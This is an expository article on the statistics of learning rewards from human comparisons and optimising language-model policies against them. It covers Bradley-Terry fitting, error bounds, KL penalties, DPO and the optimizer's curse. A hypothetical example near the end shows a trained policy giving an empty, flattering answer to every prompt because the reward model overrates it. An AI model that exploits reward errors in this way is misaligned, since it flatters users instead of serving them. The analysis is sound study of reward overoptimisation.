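# Optimising a policy against a reward estimated from finite data

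## From observations to a reward estimate to a policy

Many machine-learning systems learn what people want from a limited set of judgements and then act on what they have learned. The developer usually begins by collecting observations, such as choices between two answers, and fitting a *reward function* to them, which gives every possible action a number, higher for better. The developer then trains a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, to score as highly as possible under that function. For language models, this method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) surveys the method for statisticians. In terms familiar to them, a prompt is a covariate, an annotator's choice is a noisy comparison, and the reward is a latent utility.

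The true reward $r$ defines success, but nobody observes it directly. The estimated reward $\hat r$ is fitted to $n$ observations. Training maximises $\hat r$, but how good the policy is depends on $r$. With finite data, $\hat r$ differs from $r$, and these errors affect the policy.

### The one-step setting and regret

Most of the theory treats the problem as a single step, a setting known as a contextual bandit. A prompt $x$ arrives from a fixed distribution $\rho$. The policy $\pi$ produces a response $y$ with probability $\pi(y|x)$, the response earns $r(x,y)$, and the episode ends. A whole answer counts as one action, however many words it has. The value of a policy is its expected reward,

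$$V_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,],$$

and its *regret* is the value it gives up against the best policy $\pi^*$ under the true reward:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi)=V_r(\pi^*)-V_r(\pi).$$

Some papers call the same quantity suboptimality. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) uses it to evaluate the reward estimate, by measuring how much true reward the plug-in, or greedy, policy loses. This policy picks the response with the highest $\hat r$ for each prompt. Its loss differs from the average error in $\hat r$, because a small error can change which of the two best responses it picks, while a large error on a response that never comes near the top has no effect.

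### Fitting a reward to comparisons

People find it hard to score an answer and easier to say which of two they prefer. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. When asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that its information might be out of date. The annotator's preference for the second answer is one observation.

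To get from such choices to a reward, nearly all of this literature assumes the Bradley-Terry model. It makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. The model therefore assumes that annotators are noisy and will sometimes prefer the worse response.

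The standard estimate is the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE), the reward under which the observed choices are most probable. If the reward is linear, $r(x,y)=\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)$ with known features $\phi$, the MLE can be found by logistic regression on the feature differences $\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)$. The features usually come from the language model's final layer, which gives a vector of 4,096 numbers for LLaMA 7B. Developers often train the whole network rather than just $\theta$, but the theory mostly keeps $\phi$ fixed to make the mathematics tractable.

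Comparisons cannot determine the level of the reward, because adding a quantity $f(x)$ that depends only on the prompt leaves every choice probability unchanged. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such a shift also leaves the optimal policy unchanged, even with the penalty described below. The shift does not affect regret either, because regret compares policies on the same prompts.

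### One prompt, three responses

Suppose one prompt has three candidate responses. An existing system gives C, while A and B are new. The true rewards are 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. Annotators compare A with C five times and B with C five times. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A should win about 73% of its comparisons and B about 62%. In this sample, A happens to win three of its five comparisons and B four.

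Because each new response is compared only with C, the MLE matches the observed win rates. With C's score set to 0, A's score is $\log(3/2)=0.41$ and B's is $\log(4/1)=1.39$.

| Response | True reward | Wins against C | Fitted reward | Penalised policy (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 3 of 5 | 0.41 | 23% |
| B | 0.5 | 4 of 5 | 1.39 | 62% |
| C | 0.0 | – | 0 | 15% |

The plug-in policy picks B and earns 0.5, so its regret is 0.5. Choosing among the three responses at random would also earn 0.5 on average, so the ten comparisons and full optimisation gave no improvement over chance. B's fitted score is also almost three times its true reward. This is an instance of the *optimizer's curse*, the tendency of the option with the highest estimate to be worth less than its estimate.

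The sample is unlucky but not rare. With five comparisons per pair, B has a better record than A in about 24% of samples, and the two tie in another 25%. With a hundred comparisons per pair, B has the better record in roughly 4%.

### The penalised objective

Developers of language models rarely maximise $\hat r$ outright. They start from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically a model that has already learned from written demonstrations, and charge the new policy for moving away from it. The charge uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

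$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right],$$

which is zero when the two policies coincide, positive otherwise, and infinite if $\pi$ gives any probability to a response that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ never produces. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(x,y)]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

averaged over prompts, where $\beta>0$ sets the price of departure. (Many papers write $\eta$ for $1/\beta$.) Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

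This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Define

$$\pi_\beta(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Put the reward inside the logarithm of the KL term, and the objective for a given prompt becomes

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta).$$

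The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi=\pi_\beta$. The best penalised policy is therefore $\pi_\beta$, which reweights each response under the reference policy by the exponential of its estimated reward divided by $\beta$. As $\beta$ falls towards zero, probability concentrates on the response with the highest $\hat r$ among those that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ can produce, and as $\beta$ grows, the policy approaches $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

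With $\beta=1$ and a reference policy uniform over the three responses, the weights in the small case are 1.5, 4 and 1, which give the last column of the table. The resulting policy has a true reward of 0.54 and a regret of 0.46, slightly better than the plug-in choice because it leaves some probability on A.

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes plain regret from *regularised regret*, which is how far a policy falls short of the best achievable value of true reward minus KL penalty. With the true rewards in the formula, the policy that achieves this value puts 51% on A and 31% on B, and the fitted policy's regularised regret is 0.22. A bound on one kind of regret is not a bound on the other. Even the policy with zero regularised regret has some plain regret, because the penalty keeps it from always choosing A.

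Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, uses the closed form to skip the separate reward model. Taking logarithms in the formula for $\pi_\beta$ shows that the reward equals $\beta\log\big(\pi_\beta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$ plus $\beta\log Z(x)$. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Substituting the remaining term for the reward in the Bradley-Terry model makes the probability of every observed choice a function of the policy. DPO picks the policy that makes the observed choices most probable, so it is still an MLE, with the reward written in terms of the policy. On the ten comparisons above, with three freely adjustable probabilities, DPO returns the same 23%, 62% and 15% as the two-stage route, so dropping the explicit reward model does not by itself reduce the sampling error.

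### When the family cannot express the truth

In the small case, the fit went wrong only because the sample was small. The reward family gave each response its own score, so some setting of the scores matched the true reward, and the developer would have found it with enough comparisons. The assumption that the true reward belongs to the family the developer fits is called *realisability*.

Now suppose the reward model has a single feature, length, instead of three free scores, so that $\hat r=\theta\times\text{length}$. A has 100 words, C has 200 and B has 300. The true reward is highest for A, lowest for C and in between for B, which no value of $\theta$ can reproduce. Suppose also that the annotators compare B with C three times as often as A with C. As $n$ grows, the MLE converges to a small positive $\theta$. Longer answers then score higher, so the plug-in policy picks B, and A, the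 best response, is ranked last. The regret stays at 0.5 however large $n$ becomes. If the annotators had compared the two pairs equally often, $\theta$ would have been negative and the policy would have picked A. So when realisability fails, the mix of comparisons affects which wrong estimate the MLE converges to, as well as how fast it converges.

Nika and colleagues bound the regret of two-stage RLHF, assuming that some linear reward lies within $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ of the true reward on every prompt and response. The bound contains a part that shrinks as $n$ grows, a part due to the KL penalty, and a constant $2\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ that more data does not reduce. The factor of two arises because the approximation error can lower the best policy's estimated value by up to $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ and raise the chosen policy's by as much.

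DPO instead assumes that the policy family is rich enough to contain the optimal penalised policy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example in which this assumption fails and DPO makes the policy worse. The example has three responses with true rewards 2, 3 and 1, a uniform reference policy, and a policy with one adjustable parameter, which can raise the probability of the first response only by lowering that of the second. Most of the comparisons are between the first and third responses. The first usually wins, so DPO raises its probability and thereby lowers that of the second, which is the best response. The resulting policy has a lower average true reward than the reference policy, even with unlimited data that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The proof assumes a large $\beta$, which keeps the policy close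 to the reference, so it shows that the failure can occur but not how often it occurs in large models.

Neither two-stage RLHF nor DPO is better in general. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares them with infinite data, where the only errors come from what the reward and policy families can't represent. If the reward family contains the true reward but the policy family lacks the optimal policy, RLHF still finds the best policy available, and DPO can do worse. If only the reward family falls short, the ranking reverses. Both situations are plausible for language models. The policy family may lack the optimum because any neural policy has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses. The reward family may fall short because the reward model can be much smaller than the policy. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI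 model trained on human preferences, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and a policy with 175 billion. Most known regret bounds still assume realisability, so they cover only the error from finite data.

### Trials, robots and the question of sample size

A health planner who must choose between two treatments after a clinical trial faces the same problem, with patient outcomes in place of comparisons. Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical trial design enabling ε-optimal treatment rules*, study the rule that adopts whichever treatment did better in the trial, which is the plug-in policy. Researchers conventionally choose a trial's size to meet target error rates for a hypothesis test, usually 5% for a false positive and 10 to 20% for a false negative. These rates don't account for how much patients lose when the choice is wrong. Manski and Tetenov instead ask for a sample large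 enough to keep expected regret below $\varepsilon$ whatever the true effects are, and they prove that such a sample size exists when outcomes are bounded. They suggest setting $\varepsilon$ to the smallest clinically important difference. One study of blood-pressure drugs put this difference at 15 percentage points in the share of patients who reach their target.

Economists have also studied how to choose policies from finite data. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) traces this work from Abraham Wald's decision theory of 1950 through a 2004 paper by Manski. It notes that expected regret is an average over all the samples a study might have drawn, so a guarantee on expected regret applies to the procedure, not to the recommendation produced from one particular sample. Theorists of RLHF more often show that regret stays below a bound with probability at least $1-\delta$ over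 the draw of the data. This accounts for the risk of an unlucky sample, but a developer still cannot use it to determine whether their own sample is unlucky.

*RoDiF* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning robot policies from human feedback, describes the two-stage recipe as a common approach, with reinforcement learning or trajectory optimisation as the second stage. Robots that have no comparisons to learn from must infer a person's goals from the person's behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues show that a popular version of this method fits the same framework, because it assumes that the person's choices follow the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options.

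In each of these settings, someone has to decide how much data is enough before acting on the estimate. To do so, they need to know how large the regret is for a given $n$ and how it varies with the number of reward parameters, which responses the comparisons included, the penalty $\beta$ for leaving the reference policy, and how strongly the policy is optimised against $\hat r$.

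## How large the error in a fitted reward is

To bound regret, we first have to bound the error in $\hat r$. For linear rewards and Bradley-Terry choices, that error depends on the number of comparisons, which responses the annotators compared, and how far apart the true rewards are.

### What comparisons can identify

For comparison $i$, let $z_i=\phi(x_i,y_{i1})-\phi(x_i,y_{i2})$ be the difference between the two responses' features, and let $o_i$ be 1 if the first response wins and 0 if it loses. The average log-likelihood is

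$$\ell(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[o_i\log\sigma(\theta\cdot z_i)+(1-o_i)\log\sigma(-\theta\cdot z_i)\Big],$$

and its gradient is

$$\nabla\ell(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(o_i-\sigma(\theta\cdot z_i)\big)\,z_i.$$

The gradient is zero at the MLE, so the predicted wins equal the wins in the data when both are weighted by the features. This is why the fitted scores of A and B matched their win rates against C.

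Comparisons do not determine the level of the reward. They also do not determine the weight of any feature that takes the same value for both responses, because such a feature drops out of $z_i$. In their survey, Liu and colleagues therefore recommend either fixing a normalisation or interpreting only differences in the fitted reward.

*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an earlier paper by the same three statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024), gives an example with features $(x_1,x_2,x_1a)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ describe the prompt and $a$ describes the response. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt identify only the third weight. Zhu and colleagues require the weights to sum to zero, which supplies one of the two missing conditions. The other is harmless to leave out, because the first two weights change the reward equally for every response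 to a given prompt. Features that distinguish the available responses can cause harm if annotators rarely or never compared responses that differ in them.

### Fisher information and the standard error

The curvature of the log-likelihood determines how tightly the data pin down $\theta$. Statisticians call it the Fisher information:

$$I(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n p_i(1-p_i)\,z_iz_i^\top,\qquad p_i=\sigma(\theta\cdot z_i).$$

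If the information matrix is invertible at the true parameter $\theta^*$, the distribution of $\sqrt n(\hat\theta-\theta^*)$ approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance $I(\theta^*)^{-1}$ as $n$ grows. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest, at 1/4, when both outcomes of a comparison are equally likely, and falls towards zero as one outcome becomes certain. A comparison with a predictable result therefore carries little information about the size of the gap.

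Suppose we have 100 comparisons between two responses. If the true gap is 1, the better response wins with probability 0.73, and the standard error of the estimated gap is $1/\sqrt{100\times0.197}$, or about 0.23. If the true gap is 4, the better response wins with probability 0.98, and the standard error is about 0.75. The normal approximation is also poor in the second case. With probability about 16%, the worse response never wins, and the unconstrained MLE is then infinite because the likelihood keeps rising as the gap grows. If the worse response wins once, the estimate is 4.6, and if it wins four times, the estimate is 3.2.

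These large errors rarely change which response looks better. Ranking mistakes are more likely when the two rewards are close. With a gap of 0.1, the worse response wins the majority of 100 comparisons about 27% of the time, but choosing it loses only 0.1 in reward. Errors in large gaps matter more when the policy depends on the size of the reward, as it does under a KL penalty, or when a linear model applies the estimated weights to other prompts.

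A developer can use the normal approximation to build confidence intervals. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) does this for whole language models whose relative quality varies with the prompt. It proves that the MLE is asymptotically normal, derives confidence sets for the differences in quality on a given prompt, and uses them to build intervals for each model's rank. The proof assumes that the number of models and prompt features stays fixed as the data grow, so it doesn't cover a reward model with thousands of features and a similar number of comparisons.

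### A bound for finite samples

Zhu and colleagues bound the error without letting $n$ go to infinity. They assume that the features are fixed and have length at most $L$, that $\theta^*$ has length at most $B$, and that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. They also restrict the MLE to parameters of length at most $B$, which rules out infinite estimates. Their Lemma 3.1 then states that for any $\lambda>0$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

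$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2},\qquad \Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_iz_i^\top .$$

Here $d$ is the number of reward parameters, $C$ is a constant that does not depend on the problem, $I$ is the identity matrix, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the feature differences in the data, and $\|v\|_M=\sqrt{v^\top Mv}$. With $\lambda=0$, the left side is the root-mean-square error in the estimated reward gap over the pairs that annotators compared.

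The proof has three steps. First, every comparison contributes at least $\gamma$ times $z_iz_i^\top$ to the curvature, so moving a distance $\Delta$ away from $\theta^*$ costs at least $\gamma\|\Delta\|_\Sigma^2$ in log-likelihood, apart from the effect of the gradient at $\theta^*$. Second, the MLE fits the data at least as well as $\theta^*$ does, so the gradient must make up for that cost:

$$\gamma\|\Delta\|_\Sigma^2\le\|\nabla\ell(\theta^*)\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}\,\|\Delta\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}.$$

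Third, the gradient at $\theta^*$ is an average of $n$ independent errors with mean zero, and a concentration inequality bounds its squared norm by a constant times $(d+\log(1/\delta))/n$. Solving the resulting quadratic inequality for $\Delta$ gives the lemma.

**The norm.** Suppose annotators make 1,000 comparisons, 990 between responses that differ by one unit of length and 10 between responses that differ by one unit of politeness. Both features have a true weight of 1. The standard error is about 0.07 for the length weight and 0.71 for the politeness weight. The matrix $\Sigma$ has 0.99 and 0.01 on its diagonal, so the norm multiplies the length error by nearly 1 and the politeness error by 0.1. Each then contributes about 0.07, so the norm does not show that the politeness error is ten times larger.

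It reappears when a policy chooses between responses whose features differ by some vector $u$. The error in the estimated gap is at most

$$|(\hat\theta-\theta^*)\cdot u|\le\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma}\,\|u\|_{\Sigma^{-1}},$$

and the last factor is about 1 for a unit of length and 10 for a unit of politeness. If nobody had compared politeness at all, $\Sigma$ would have no inverse and the factor would be infinite. The term with $\lambda$ handles that case. Zhu and colleagues suggest making $\lambda B^2$ about as large as the main term, but in a direction without comparisons the lemma then limits the error only to a multiple of $B$, which the restriction on $\theta$ already implied. The bound can therefore go to zero as $n$ grows while a policy that maximises $\hat r$ keeps a constant regret.

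**The constant γ.** This is the smallest value that $p(1-p)$ can take. If the reward gap can be as large as $R$, then

$$\gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{R}+e^{-R}},$$

which is close to $e^{-R}$ for large $R$. Zhu and colleagues state the lemma with $R=LB$. Two rewards that each lie between $-LB$ and $LB$ can differ by $2LB$, however, and their proof uses this larger range. For a range of 1, $\gamma$ is 0.197. It falls to 0.018 for a range of 4 and to 0.0003 for a range of 8. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows with $1/\gamma^2$, so widening the range from 1 to 4 multiplies it by about 124.

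The normal approximation scales with $1/\gamma$ instead of $1/\gamma^2$ and gives a factor of 11. The rest of the factor in the proof comes from treating each outcome as maximally noisy, even when it is nearly certain. For 100 comparisons and a limit of 4 on the gap, the bound with $C=1$ and $\delta=0.05$ is about 11, although an estimate and a truth that both lie between −4 and 4 cannot differ by more than 8. The lemma is more useful for showing how the error scales than for choosing a sample size. With the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B and a range of 4, its main term falls to 1 only after 13 million comparisons, while the normal approximation gives 230,000 or fewer.

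### Rankings of several responses

Annotators can also rank $K$ responses at once. In the Plackett-Luce model, the annotator picks the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on. A developer can maximise the likelihood of the whole ranking, or split it into $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and fit the Bradley-Terry model to those, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Zhu and colleagues prove that both estimates converge to the true parameter. The estimate from split pairs converges because under Plackett-Luce each pair, taken by itself, follows the Bradley-Terry model.

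The split estimate treats the pairs from one ranking as independent, which they are not, so its asymptotic variance is at least as large as that of the full MLE. In simulations with three features and up to 500 rankings, Zhu and colleagues found that the full MLE had a smaller error, and the gap was wider for rankings of nine than for rankings of four. Their finite-sample bound for the full MLE has an extra factor of $K^2$ compared with the bound for the split estimate, but they attribute this to a loose proof.

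When all $K$ rewards are equal, both variances have simple formulas, and the full MLE lowers the variance by about 6% for $K=4$ and 12% for $K=9$. Underestimating the standard error is a larger danger. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs but provides only as much information as about 12 independent comparisons, so a developer who fits the 36 pairs as if they were independent would report a standard error 1.8 times too small.

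### Neural reward models

When developers train the whole network, the reward is no longer linear in its parameters, so $d$ does not measure how flexible the family is. Theorists use the *covering number* instead. The argument is simplest for a family of $N$ candidate rewards that includes the true one.

For each wrong candidate, compare its choice probability $q$ with the true probability $p$ through

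$$H^2=\mathbb E\Big[1-\sqrt{pq}-\sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)}\Big],$$

averaged over the distribution of comparisons. The chance that the candidate fits $n$ comparisons at least as well as the truth is at most $(1-H^2)^n$, which is below $e^{-nH^2}$. Adding up these chances over all $N$ candidates shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the MLE has $H^2\le\log(N/\delta)/n$. The mean squared error in the choice probabilities is at most twice that. Dividing by $\gamma^2$ converts it into an error in reward gaps:

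$$\mathbb E\big[(\text{error in the reward gap})^2\big]\le\frac{2\log(N/\delta)}{\gamma^2n}.$$

Most families are infinite, and $N$ is then replaced by the covering number, the smallest number of functions such that every reward in the family lies within a small distance of one of them. For linear rewards, the logarithm of the covering number is roughly $d\log n$, so the result agrees with Lemma 3.1 up to a logarithmic factor. The error is again averaged over the kinds of pairs that annotators compared, so a network can still have a large error on other kinds of pairs.

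Applying this to a neural network requires assuming realisability and that training finds the weights with the highest likelihood. The second assumption is harmless for linear rewards, whose log-likelihood has no local maxima apart from the global one, but doubtful for a network. The covering number must also be small enough for the bound to be informative. Standard estimates of its logarithm grow with the number of weights, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters would need billions of comparisons. Reward models learn to predict preferences from far fewer, which counting weights cannot explain. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that nobody can compute such a bound for a family of unknown complexity.

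Another approach bounds the error in the network's parameters directly. Zhu and colleagues extend their lemma to smooth nonlinear rewards, but their bound contains a term that depends on the curvature of the reward function and does not shrink with $n$. Chen and colleagues remove that term. They assume that the reward is smooth in its parameters, that the true parameter belongs to the family and lies within a small enough region, and that $n$ is large enough. They also replace the feature differences in $\Sigma$ with differences between the reward's gradients, and require the smallest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix to be positive. That matrix is a sum of $n$ rank-one terms, so the condition fails whenever the model has more parameters than there are comparisons, as is the case for large reward models trained in full. The result can therefore apply to a small nonlinear model, or to a large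 one in which the developer trains only a few parameters.

### When raters are biased

All these bounds assume that annotators are noisy but unbiased. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies raters who score responses on an absolute scale and distort the true reward. The distortion keeps the order of the responses, so unlimited data would still reveal the best one. In the paper's main example, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a response with true reward $r$ gets an average rating of $r^2$.

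Such a distortion slows learning. If two responses have true rewards of 0 and $\varepsilon$, their average ratings differ by only $\varepsilon^2$, while the noise in an average of $n$ ratings is of order $1/\sqrt n$. The developer cannot reliably tell the responses apart until $\varepsilon^2$ exceeds $1/\sqrt n$, so they may still choose a response whose true reward is lower by about $n^{-1/4}$. Ji and colleagues prove a lower bound of this order on regret for a rule that acts on the ratings, even when the data cover every response evenly. Halving the regret then takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt n$.

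Ji and colleagues recover the $1/\sqrt n$ rate for comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model, using a method that penalises poorly covered responses. Their analysis favours comparisons over ratings, but it assumes that only the ratings are biased. When they put the same distortion into both, the advantage disappears. With two responses and evenly spread data, ratings need fewer samples than comparisons as long as the variance of the rating noise is at most 4, which is large for rewards between 0 and 1. Since methods based on comparisons have worked well, Ji and colleagues conclude that comparisons probably do contain less bias in practice, but a measurement of annotators' bias would be better evidence.

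Biased comparisons also leave an error that more data cannot remove, because the MLE converges to the distorted reward. If annotators respond to $r^2$, the fitted rewards of A, B and C approach 1, 0.25 and 0 instead of 1, 0.5 and 0. The plug-in policy still picks A. The penalised policy with $\beta=1$ converges to probabilities of 54%, 26% and 20%, whereas the true rewards would give 51%, 31% and 19%.

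### Choosing which comparisons to buy

Since the error depends on $\Sigma$, a developer can reduce it by choosing comparisons well. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking about the pair whose feature difference the existing data cover worst, as measured by $\|z\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}$. The active-learning method of Liu and colleagues refines this idea and chooses the annotator as well. In their model, all annotators share the same true reward but differ in a rationality parameter $b$, which can vary with the subject of the prompt and multiplies the reward gap in the choice probability. One comparison then adds

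$$b^2\,p(1-p)\,zz^\top,\qquad p=\sigma(b\,\theta\cdot z),$$

to the information matrix. The method seeks a *D-optimal design*, one that maximises the determinant of this matrix and so minimises the volume of the confidence region around $\hat\theta$. Because $p$ depends on the unknown $\theta$, the algorithm works in rounds. It computes the information under the current estimate, picks the pair and annotator that raise the determinant most, collects the answer and refits. If $H$ is the information gathered so far, the best choice is the one with the largest $b^2p(1-p)\,z^\top H^{-1}z$. This is Zhu and colleagues' criterion with an extra weight for how informative the answer will be.

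The most rational annotator is not always the most informative about the size of a reward gap. For a true gap of 1, the weight $b^2p(1-p)$ is 0.20 at $b=1$, peaks at 0.44 near $b=2.4$ and drops to 0.005 at $b=10$. An annotator with $b=10$ almost always picks the better response, which reveals little about how much better it is. Liu and colleagues infer that legal questions should not go only to lawyers. This follows if laypeople are noisier judges of the same reward. If they have a different bias, as in Ji and colleagues' model, their answers shift the estimate towards the wrong reward. If the developer only needs to know which of two responses is better, a single answer from a lawyer is more useful than one from a layperson.

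The choice of criterion also matters. Suppose a developer can collect at most 30 comparisons among A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0.

| Comparisons | Standard error of the A–B gap | Determinant of information |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of A with C, 15 of B with C | 0.79 | 10.4 |
| 10 of each pair | 0.54 | 14.8 |
| 30 of A with B | 0.38 | 0 |

If the decision is between A and B, the last design is the best of the three, yet its determinant is zero because it leaves C's score unknown. D-optimality suits a developer who doesn't yet know which responses the policy will have to choose between. Liu and colleagues defend it on that ground, since a poorly measured direction anywhere could produce a wrong ranking. The first design, which the developer in the original case used, is the worst for deciding between A and B.

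Liu and colleagues prove that their estimate is asymptotically normal with the D-optimal covariance, even though each question depends on earlier answers. Their regret bound for a policy trained with a pessimistic objective still shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ up to logarithms, so better questions improve only the constant. The bound contains the factor $\|M^{-1/2}\,\mathbb E[\phi(x,\pi^*(x))]\|$, where $M$ is the information matrix of the optimal design. This factor is smaller when the data cover the best policy's responses well. A larger determinant of $M$ usually reduces it, but not always. The algorithm also selects its questions from a fixed pool, so they cannot include responses that only the newly trained policy would write.

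## Why maximising an estimate favours its errors

The error bounds for $\hat r$ limit its average error over the distribution of pairs that annotators compared. Training moves the policy away from that distribution, towards responses with a high $\hat r$. Some of these responses are good, and others merely have scores that are too high. The resulting regret depends on the error in $\hat r$ under both the trained policy and the policy it is measured against.

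### Three sources of regret

Let $\hat\pi$ be the trained policy and $\pi^*$ the comparator. Adding and subtracting their estimated values splits the regret into three terms:

$$V_r(\pi^*)-V_r(\hat\pi)=\underbrace{V_r(\pi^*)-V_{\hat r}(\pi^*)}_{\text{comparator underrated}}+\underbrace{V_{\hat r}(\pi^*)-V_{\hat r}(\hat\pi)}_{\text{optimisation gap}}+\underbrace{V_{\hat r}(\hat\pi)-V_r(\hat\pi)}_{\text{trained policy overrated}}.$$

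This is an identity, so it needs no assumptions. The optimisation gap is positive only if training stops before $\hat\pi$ scores as well as the comparator under $\hat r$. If training finds the maximum of $\hat r$, the gap is zero or negative. In the earlier example with three responses, the fitted reward is 0.59 too low for A and 0.89 too high for B, and it is 0.98 higher for B than for A. The regret is therefore $0.59-0.98+0.89=0.5$.

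The same identity holds for regularised regret. The KL penalty does not depend on the reward, so it cancels from both error terms and remains only in the optimisation gap.

Suppose $\hat r$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $r$ on every prompt and response. Each error term is then at most $\varepsilon$, so a fully optimised policy has regret of at most $2\varepsilon$. The bound cannot be improved in general. If A is better than B by $2\varepsilon$, and $\hat r$ is $\varepsilon$ too low for A and $\varepsilon$ too high for B, their estimates tie and the policy may pick B. The constant $2\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ in the bound of Nika and colleagues comes from the same argument.

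A uniform bound has to cover every response the policy could write, including those that nobody has seen. Developers can usually measure only an average error on held-out data, and a small average error does not guarantee low regret. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, relate the two:

$$|V_{\hat r}(\pi)-V_r(\pi)|\le \mathcal C(\pi)\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\big[(\hat r-r)^2\big]},\qquad \mathcal C(\pi)=\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\left[\left(\frac{\text{probability under }\pi}{\text{probability in the data}}\right)^2\right]}.$$

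The proof rewrites the average error under $\pi$ as a weighted average over the data and applies the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The factor $\mathcal C(\pi)$, a kind of concentrability coefficient, equals 1 if the policy's responses are distributed like the data and grows as the policy moves away from that distribution.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and for every prompt, one in 10,000 responses in the data is an empty, flattering answer. The reward model scores this answer 1, but its true reward is 0. All other scores are exact, and the highest is 0.9. The root-mean-square error is 0.01, and a held-out set of 1,000 responses has a 90% chance of containing no flattering answer. The plug-in policy nevertheless gives that answer to every prompt, and its regret is 0.9. For this policy $\mathcal C$ is 100, so the bound on its error is $100\times0.01=1$, which is exactly how much the reward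 model overrates the policy.

### The optimizer's curse

The flattery in this example is a systematic error, but maximising an estimate also favours overrated options when the only error is random noise. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed this in *The Optimizer's Curse* for decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the values of several alternatives and recommends the one with the highest estimate.

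Assume that each estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over repeated samples. Let $\hat k$ be the option with the highest estimate and $k^*$ the option that is truly best. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out the proof in one line:

$$\hat r(\hat k)-r(\hat k)\;\ge\;\hat r(\hat k)-r(k^*)\;\ge\;\hat r(k^*)-r(k^*).$$

The left inequality holds because no option is truly better than $k^*$, and the right one because no option has a higher estimate than $\hat k$. Since $k^*$ does not depend on the sample, the right-hand side is zero on average. The left-hand side, which is how much the estimate overstates the value of $\hat k$, is therefore at least zero on average, and strictly positive on average if some other option has any chance of getting a higher estimate than $k^*$.

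In the clearest case, $K$ options have the same true value, and their estimates are independent and normally distributed with standard error $\sigma$. Smith and Winkler found that the highest estimate overstates the true value by $0.85\sigma$ on average for three options and $1.54\sigma$ for ten. The same calculation gives $2.51\sigma$ for 100 options and $3.24\sigma$ for 1,000. The average overstatement never exceeds $\sigma\sqrt{2\log K}$, so it grows slowly with the number of options. It is proportional to $\sigma$, so four times as much data halves it.

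All the options are equally good in this case, so the regret is zero even though the estimate overstates the chosen option's reward on average. In the three-term decomposition with ten options, the comparator's error averages zero, the optimisation gap averages $-1.54\sigma$ and the trained policy's error averages $+1.54\sigma$.

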